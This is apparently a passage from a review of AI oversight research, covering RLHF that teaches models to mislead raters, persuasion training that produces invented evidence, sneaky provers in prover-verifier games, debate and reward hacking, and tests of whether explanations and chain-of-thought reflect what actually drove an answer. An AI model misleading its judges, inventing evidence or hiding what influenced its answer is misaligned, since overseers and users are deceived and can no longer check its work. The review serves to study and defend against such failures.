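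In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other had learned from the general preferences of people comparing chatbots online. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average, but it earned the reward by passing the two easiest. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

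Human raters then judged answers the models gave before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
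| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the second row, the raters ended up less accurate than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so their low accuracy wasn't due to less effort.

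Before training, the models often contradicted themselves when they argued for a wrong answer. Contradictions like these helped readers catch wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. After training, the models' arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they invented, such as statistics, was more believable. Wrong programs written before training usually failed the rater's first test, while some written after training passed every test the rater wrote. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic.

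When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that those flaws were largely bugs. The reward model for the questions was never given the passage, so it couldn't tell which answer was right. The software also cut short the passage given to the model being trained, and in nearly nine cases out of ten the remaining text didn't settle the question. Under these conditions, a model can become more persuasive but hardly more accurate. They fixed these problems in one of the three experiments and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and they found no evidence that the model was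 learning to exploit its reward. They did not repeat the tests with human raters.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real raters don't have time to read long documents. That is true of many overseers, but it doesn't explain why they also withheld the passage from the model. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to persuade when the reward contains almost no information about correctness, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does so. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

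### Rewarding persuasion directly

Some newer experiments explicitly reward models for being persuasive. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played a juror, and the prosecutor's reward was mostly the change in the juror's stated probability of guilt over three rounds.

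When the juror started at 10%, training the model Qwen3-4B raised the juror's final probability from 59% to 96%. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a man shot during a ghost scare, for example, the model invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, but the reward didn't distinguish them from inventions.

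As training went on, the model got worse at recognizing invented claims, even when asked outside the trial, which made it less useful to ask the model whether its evidence was real. So some of the inventions were probably mistakes rather than lies, though an overseer who believes them is misled either way. Training the model to detect inventions did not reliably make it more honest. A combination of instructions, good examples and penalties for misleading tactics worked best, but the penalties required a complete list of the real evidence.

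*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to score well with one AI judge can also learn to mislead other, more capable judges. Both studies used AI models as the audience, so neither measured how often people would believe the same outputs.

### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding a model only for correct answers avoids teaching it to persuade, but can make its written solutions unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. The model solved more problems, but it wrote longer solutions and tried several methods for each problem, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less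 accurate.

The solutions had lost *legibility*, which is how easily a weaker checker, human or machine, can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues tried to preserve it with a game adapted from a 2021 proposal by Cem Anil and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The researchers divide a set of problems with known answers into two halves, one for training each player.
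2. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. A much larger model, the *prover*, receives problems along with a role. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The round ends when the sneaky solutions score as well as the correct ones.
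5. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, including those that fooled earlier verifiers, and a new prover then trains against it.

The exact reward gives priority to convincing the verifier. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. If the solution that scored 2 is correct, its reward is 1.5, its score minus the average. If the one that scored 1 is incorrect, its reward is −0.5. The other two each get −1, whether they are correct or not. A correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing therefore gets a lower reward than an incorrect one that scores slightly above average. In the sneaky role, the first two rewards have the opposite sign.

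Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could recognize a sneaky solution without finding its mistake.

As the rounds went on, sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool the verifier, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

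The sneaky solutions improved too. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, but a later one's only mistake might be an equation that didn't match the words of the problem. The contractors became less accurate at judging them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part was a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds, it supports the idea that the same features make an error hard to find for both small models and people. It would also mean that the game produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which a developer would have to keep out of use.

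Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. They think their measurement may exaggerate it, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to write up the solution.

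### Separating the solver from the translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a *solver* for correctness and then leave it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solutions in a form that a verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones.

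They prove a theorem about the version of this game in which the verifier moves first and both translators make the best possible reply. The players are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them can do better by changing strategy, exactly when three conditions hold:

- the translator always keeps the solver's answer;
- the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is right;
- the verifier rejects every text whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

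The last two conditions are a form of completeness and soundness. The third condition follows because a sneaky translator would use any convincing argument for a wrong answer, and the verifier could then do better by rejecting it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the verifier uses the reasoning, because it allows the verifier to be any function, including one that already contains the answer to every problem. With such a verifier, a translation consisting only of the number "8" would meet all three conditions if 8 were the solver's answer. In practice, the verifier is a small model that trains on different problems from the translator, so it can't simply look up the answers and is more likely to use the reasoning.

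Kim and Lee trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, as solver and translator, with a smaller model as verifier. They tested the results on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but this was nearly inevitable once the translator had learned to copy the solver's answers, which it did 99.8% of the time. The ordinary game may also have done badly because its prover, as Kim and Lee point out, couldn't reason privately before writing its proof.

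The evidence that the translations became more legible is limited. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the translations generally became shorter and better organized, but no human raters tested them.

The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and a translator that keeps the solver's answers must also write up the wrong ones. In the theorem's version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making even the wrong answers convincing. In the experiment, Kim and Lee penalized it for this, which was possible because they knew the right answers.

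A translation can be easy to check without explaining anything. Suppose a farm has 20 animals, all hens or cows, with 56 legs between them, and the solver's answer is 8 cows. One translation might be the certificate "8 cows and 12 hens make 20 animals, with 32 + 24 = 56 legs." Another might explain that 20 hens would have 40 legs and that replacing a hen with a cow adds two, so the 16 extra legs require 8 cows. The second translation shows where the 8 comes from, and a reader could use the same method if there were 60 legs.

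The game doesn't reward the second translation more than the first. The verifier might even accept the first more readily, since it involves only a little arithmetic. This doesn't matter to an overseer who only has to approve the answer, but it does to one who wants to learn the method. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, so even a faithful translation may contain reasoning that the solver never used.

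### Training with a critic

Debate is another way to make approval a better reward, because a critic can point out mistakes that the judge would miss. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant improvement.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with more capable models at Google DeepMind. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers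 used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting errors in how people or programs calculate it. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed near that level for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

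Two percentage points is a small gain, and the greater stability probably matters more. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they won't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge as well. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for a careful objection. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to go wrong in this way unless designers restrict the players. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues, from about the same time, in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

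*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps, without training any models. It used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged it. In consultancy, only the proposer addressed the judge, arguing for its answer. In debate, a critic first decided whether it agreed with the answer, and then the critic and the proposer both addressed the judge. Unlike the advisers and debaters in many earlier trials, none of these models had to defend an answer the researchers had assigned.

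The researchers scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the answer themselves:

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
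| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The range for the third pair reflects two ways of instructing the judge. The changes for the last two pairs could easily be chance.

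In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the debate. The benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

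Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add mathematics problems in an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability. Their earlier paper found that the judge's general ability did not predict the result.

A more accurate judge should provide better rewards, particularly if it approves fewer wrong answers, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may be less accurate once a model has been trained to get its approval. In Kenton and colleagues' work, for example, long-winded critics appeared only during training.

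### Small models in place of people

Researchers use small models as judges because they cost less than human judges and don't tire. They hope that a solution a small model can check will also be easy for a person to check. Kirchner and colleagues' main result supports this, but it didn't hold in another of their experiments. When they dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, later verifiers were harder to exploit, but the contractors judged the solutions no more accurately. This comparison came from a flawed pilot study.

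The size of the verifier also mattered. The game produced accurate but hard-to-read solutions when the verifier was as large as the prover. It became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. A developer who wanted solutions that people can check would therefore need human raters to find the right verifier size.

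People and small models can also respond differently to the same kind of argument. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges became more accurate after reading debates, but weaker AI models did not correct their judgments in the same way. A failed experiment with a small model as judge is therefore weak evidence that debate would fail with people. A successful one may depend on abilities that people lack, such as reading a long program without losing concentration.

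Nearly all of these experiments used problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, needed the answers to calculate rewards, so neither method applies directly to a problem nobody has solved. Developers could train a model on solved problems and hope it will write equally legible solutions to unsolved ones, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether legibility carries over to other kinds of problem. Kenton and colleagues' method doesn't use the answers in training, which makes it more relevant to an overseer who doesn't know them.

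All three methods counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was unsound. A solution with two mistakes that cancel out would therefore count as correct. That may not matter for a school problem, but an overseer who relied on the same reasoning in another case could be badly misled.

### Training a model to satisfy a fixed checker

In 2025, Noga Amit and colleagues described *self-proving models*, which do not use a learned judge. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the model has to prove each answer to a fixed verifier that people specified by hand. The verifier queries the model during training and every time someone uses it.

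A suitable task would be to find the largest whole number that divides both 84 and 30. A model could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. A simple program can confirm that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

Because the verifier is sound against every possible prover, training can't make it accept wrong answers more often than its known error rate, which is zero in this example. A model trained to produce answers the verifier accepts can therefore gain almost nothing from persuasion, and has to find correct answers and prove them.

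The model's success has no such guarantee, and researchers can only measure how often it convinces the verifier on a typical range of problems. If it succeeds on 95% of them, the overseer has no proven answer for the other 5% but knows which ones they are. With a learned verifier, the overseer can't identify every failure, because the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

The method works only where someone can write a sound verifier. That is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows how to write one for the questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues gave their raters.

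## Testing whether an explanation has informed its reader

When nobody can write a sound verifier for a question, an overseer may have only an explanation to rely on. The feeling of having understood it is unreliable, so overseers need to test what the explanation helps them do. They can try to predict the system's other answers, solve new problems, or find mistakes in the argument. They can also check whether the stated reasons actually produced the answer.

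### Predicting the system's answers

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict what a system will do. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a model that answers that eagles can fly, with the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers questions, even though eagles do fly.

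Early experiments often couldn't show whether explanations helped people predict a system's answers. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, fixed several problems. They tested people on cases other than the ones explained, so that no explanation could reveal the system's answer. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanations. They used equal numbers of cases that the system got right and wrong, because otherwise people could do well just by working out the correct answer themselves. They also made people predict every case, so that an explanation that applied to only a few cases gained no advantage.

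The study's 32 students made over 2,100 predictions about programs that classified film reviews or guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped on any test. LIME, a method that lists the features that weighed most in a decision, raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points. Showing people a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points. The researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, so chance could account for one of these results. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them. They rated a combination of methods among the best, but it produced no clear improvement.

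Explanations written by language models have a similar problem. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it said yes, because people in Muslim countries don't commonly eat pork. But it said no when they asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. Across many such yes-or-no follow-up questions, the models' answers matched what their explanations led readers to expect about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers were no better at predicting the answers from explanations that people found more plausible.

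The 80% figure doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because readers might have predicted many of the answers without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure the improvement, as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations removed 9 of every 30 errors, and the gain is 0.3. A negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

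Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differed in one or two respects. Five other language models made the predictions. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predicting models' errors, depending on which model wrote the explanations. The gain was largest on diabetes cases and smallest on moral dilemmas.

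In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. All five predictors were wrong after reading explanations like this one, which made up roughly 5% to 15% of the total. Some explanations can therefore be very misleading even when the average result is good.

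Most of the gain didn't depend on information available only to the model itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the predictors kept about nine-tenths of the gain. The remaining tenth is some evidence that models can report on their own workings. But a high score on this test doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

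It also doesn't show that people would benefit. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict, but the more striking result is that confidence rose much more than accuracy.

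Participants' comments suggest why. People did well when an explanation stated a rule that also covered the new question, such as a fact about which students receive free school lunches. They did worse when an explanation contained a vivid detail that was irrelevant to the new question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Language models doing the same task gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model. They agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are doubtful substitutes for human readers.

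### How a prediction test can mislead

Predictors can score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the answers of programs that sort texts into categories. One program read short biographies and chose between occupations such as dentist, physician and surgeon. The program had misclassified half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50%. But predictors that saw only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70% on several sets of texts, because they made many of the same mistakes as the programs. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

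Hiding the class names to prevent this, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. Poché and colleagues included an explanation that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon", with nothing about how the program made its choices, and it scored higher than every real explanation they tested. An overseer who runs a prediction test should therefore also test an explanation that deliberately leaves out how the program makes its choices, and distrust any real explanation that scores no higher.

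Open-ended tasks are harder to score. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the wording.

An overseer with access to the system can change the input and see what happens instead of relying on prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this process. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model's answer was 2 to 9, apparently because the names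 "max" and "min" suggested a range. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one.

A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. The result strongly supports the claim that the names caused the error, though the researchers warn that such explanations may still be incomplete. They also gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effects of such changes. For claims whose edits changed the behaviour, one tool's output stated both a cause and its effect in only 0.6% of cases, so the predictor usually had to guess how the two were connected.

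### Solving new problems

A reader can use a rule to predict a system's answers without understanding why the rule works. Some philosophers treat understanding as an ability, and on that view a better test is whether the reader can do something new. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the strongest evidence that an AI system had taught scientists successfully would be that they could solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that had been beyond them.

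The best-known attempt at such a test used chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They kept only patterns that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They call each remaining pattern a concept, and each came with a set of positions in which it mattered.

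Four of the world's leading grandmasters then went through three stages:

1. They chose the best move in positions drawn from three or four concepts, with four positions for each.
2. They studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any explanation in words.
3. They chose moves in new positions drawn from the same concepts.

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and planned to bring it to the good square afterwards. The advanced pawn weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and still have the better position.

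| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three, and worse on two. If studying had made no difference, eight or more improvements among the ten concepts that changed would be about as likely as eight or more heads in ten coin tosses, which happens about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

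More seriously, the players had no comparison group. They may have learned only that the puzzles had surprising answers and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they can't rule it out. They did make the right comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. It also got better at positions unrelated to the concept. A similar experiment on people could show half the players AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions.

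The scoring may also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a more familiar one, which counted as wrong.

More importantly, "correct" meant the move that AlphaZero had chosen, so a player who learned one of its mistakes would have scored higher. That hardly matters in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but it would matter to an overseer who doesn't yet know whether a system is right. An overseer should mark answers to new problems against an independent source, such as a calculation or an experiment.

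In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), one group studies examples, another studies a machine's explanation, and both then answer new questions. The difference between their average scores measures the effect of the explanation. Using separate groups keeps researchers from mistaking practice for learning. The researchers concluded that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which cases to ask about next.

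### Finding the flaw

Someone who understands an argument should notice when a step is wrong. To test this, a colleague can put an error in one step of some explanations, mix them with unaltered ones, and ask the overseer to pick out the faulty ones. The unaltered explanations are essential because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

An overseer can also use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain, a method software testers call *error seeding*. Suppose a colleague plants ten errors in a long explanation, and the overseer finds eight of them along with four that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the overseer has also found about 80% of the real errors, so there were about five and about one remains.

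The weak point is the assumption that planted errors are as hard to find as the model's own. A person who plants errors tends to choose ones that are easy to describe, such as a reversed inequality, while a model trained to convince its judge may make subtler ones, as the sneaky provers did in later rounds of Kirchner and colleagues' game. The overseer also knows that some explanations contain errors, and so is more alert than during ordinary work.

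In another version of the test, the overseer asks the system for an equally fluent case for the opposite answer, then tries to tell which answer is right. If they do no better than chance, the original explanation gave them little reason to accept its conclusion, however convincing it seemed. Like the feeling of clarity, a convincing explanation is evidence only to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. If a system can write a convincing explanation for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, reading one raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to only about 53%. If the system could write one for only 10% of wrong answers, the probability would rise to 90%.

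Chen and colleagues tried something similar with questions that a model had answered correctly. They made the model explain the answer it had not chosen, and then checked its replies to follow-up questions. When the model explained its answers normally, its replies matched what readers would expect from the explanation 83.4% of the time, compared with only 38.2% for the forced explanations. Follow-up questions can therefore expose an explanation that conflicts with the model's other answers. They are less useful against a model that is consistently wrong, because its explanation and its replies would share the same mistake.

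Readers can also pass the opposite-answer test for the wrong reason. A model may write less fluently when it defends an answer it would not normally give, and readers may then recognize the style without looking at the argument. Matching the two explanations for length and tone makes this less likely, but asking readers to point to the false step is a better safeguard.

### Comparing the reasons with the cause

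Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers often treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether the text is faithful by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). In another, they suggested a wrong answer. Such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they reviewed for answers that followed a hint, only one mentioned the hint. Anthropic ran similar tests in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

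How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An overseer who saw only the first figure would think the model almost always disclosed what influenced its reasoning.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because if a hint no longer changes a model's answer, the test can't show whether the model would have mentioned it. But subtler influences still change models' answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on questions such as whether a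 county should resettle Afghan refugees, and included information about the user's own preferences. This was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. It came either in the user's message or through a tool, as it might if an agent had looked up the user's files.

The researchers looked for more than a mention of the user's preference. They counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to adapt the answer to it. They then calculated how often a model adapted its answer without saying so:

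unstated influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half of the answers follow the preference and this influence is stated in the reasoning for 60% of those, the unstated influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

Answers followed the preference about half the time, regardless of how the models received it. But all 15 models stated their decision less often when the information came through a tool than through a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. This is a problem for people who oversee agents, because agents get much of their information through tools.

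These rates are approximate. Gema and colleagues used one language model to judge the reasoning and a second to check the judgments. The second found stated decisions more often for every model, although it confirmed the main pattern. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Reasoning from Kimi K2.6 showed signs of this in 14% of cases in one condition, and the researchers excluded such cases from their main results. A hint test also covers only the influence that the researchers planted, so a model could report every hint and still leave out whatever usually determines its answers.

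Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation can give the same outputs as a model without describing the same steps. A person who adds 99 by adding 100 and subtracting 1 always gets the same result as someone who adds the digits in columns, so no list of sums and answers could show which method was used. To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to look inside it or change something that affects only one of the methods.

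An unfaithful account can still contain a valid argument, such as the pairing proof given by a model that had memorized the sum. An overseer who finds that an account is unfaithful therefore learns little about whether the answer is correct, but has reason not to rely on the argument to predict the model's next answer.

### One explanation, four tests

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 7,254 is divisible by 9, and has accidentally left a note in the message that reads "answer key: yes". The system replies:

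"Yes. The digits add up to 7 + 2 + 5 + 4 = 18, which is divisible by 9. This works because 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of 9, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9."

To test prediction, the overseer changes the last digit to get 7,255. Its digits add up to 19, so the overseer expects the system to answer no. If the system answers yes, its explanation is a poor guide to how it answers. The overseer should choose numbers they can't divide in their head, or they may predict correctly without using the explanation.

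To test transfer, a reader asks whether adding the digits also works as a divisibility test for 3 and for 7. It works for 3, because 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of 3. It fails for 7, because 10 is three more than a multiple of 7. For example, the digits of 16 add up to 7, but 16 isn't divisible by 7. Someone who has only memorized the rule for 9 can predict the system's answers but will get stuck here.

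To test error detection, a colleague replaces the reason with "This works because 9 is a square number." The answer is still right and the sentence still sounds mathematical, but 4 is a square number too, so the altered reason would equally support the same rule for 4. That rule is false, because the digits of 13 add up to 4 and 13 isn't divisible by 4. The colleague can also write an explanation for the answer "no" that gives the sum of the digits as 17. A reader who adds them will find the mistake.

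To test faithfulness, the overseer changes the note to "answer key: no" and asks again. Suppose the system now says no and gives the total as 17. The system evidently took its answer from the note and produced arithmetic to match. Its original argument was still valid, and 7,254 is 9 × 806. The overseer can keep the original answer but shouldn't rely on the system for the next number.

The tests catch different failures:

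| What has gone wrong | Prediction | Transfer | Error detection | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system copies the note | Only if the note changes | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The reader knows the rule but not the reason | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the flaw is in the reason | Misses it |
| The system always adds digits to test for 7, and says so | Misses it | Only if the overseer checks by division | Catches it | Misses it |

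In the last case, the system's answers are easy to predict and its explanations describe its method accurately. It would label 16, 25 and 34 as divisible by 7 and give its real reason each time. An overseer who tested only whether the answers were predictable and the explanations faithful would find nothing wrong with the system.

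## AI work accepted on machine checks: mathematics and software in 2026

An overseer can run these tests only if there is an explanation to test. In November 2026, mathematicians received a machine-checked proof of one of the most famous claims in mathematics, with no explanation of why it works. Experts declared the proof correct within a day, but mathematicians are still trying to understand it. Programmers face a similar problem when an AI system writes more code than anyone can read, but they usually have to rely on software tests, which are much weaker evidence than a proof.

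### A proof without a paper

The *Riemann hypothesis* dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers a + bi, where the sum may have no value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that a = ½ at all of those other points. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is about as small as it could be.

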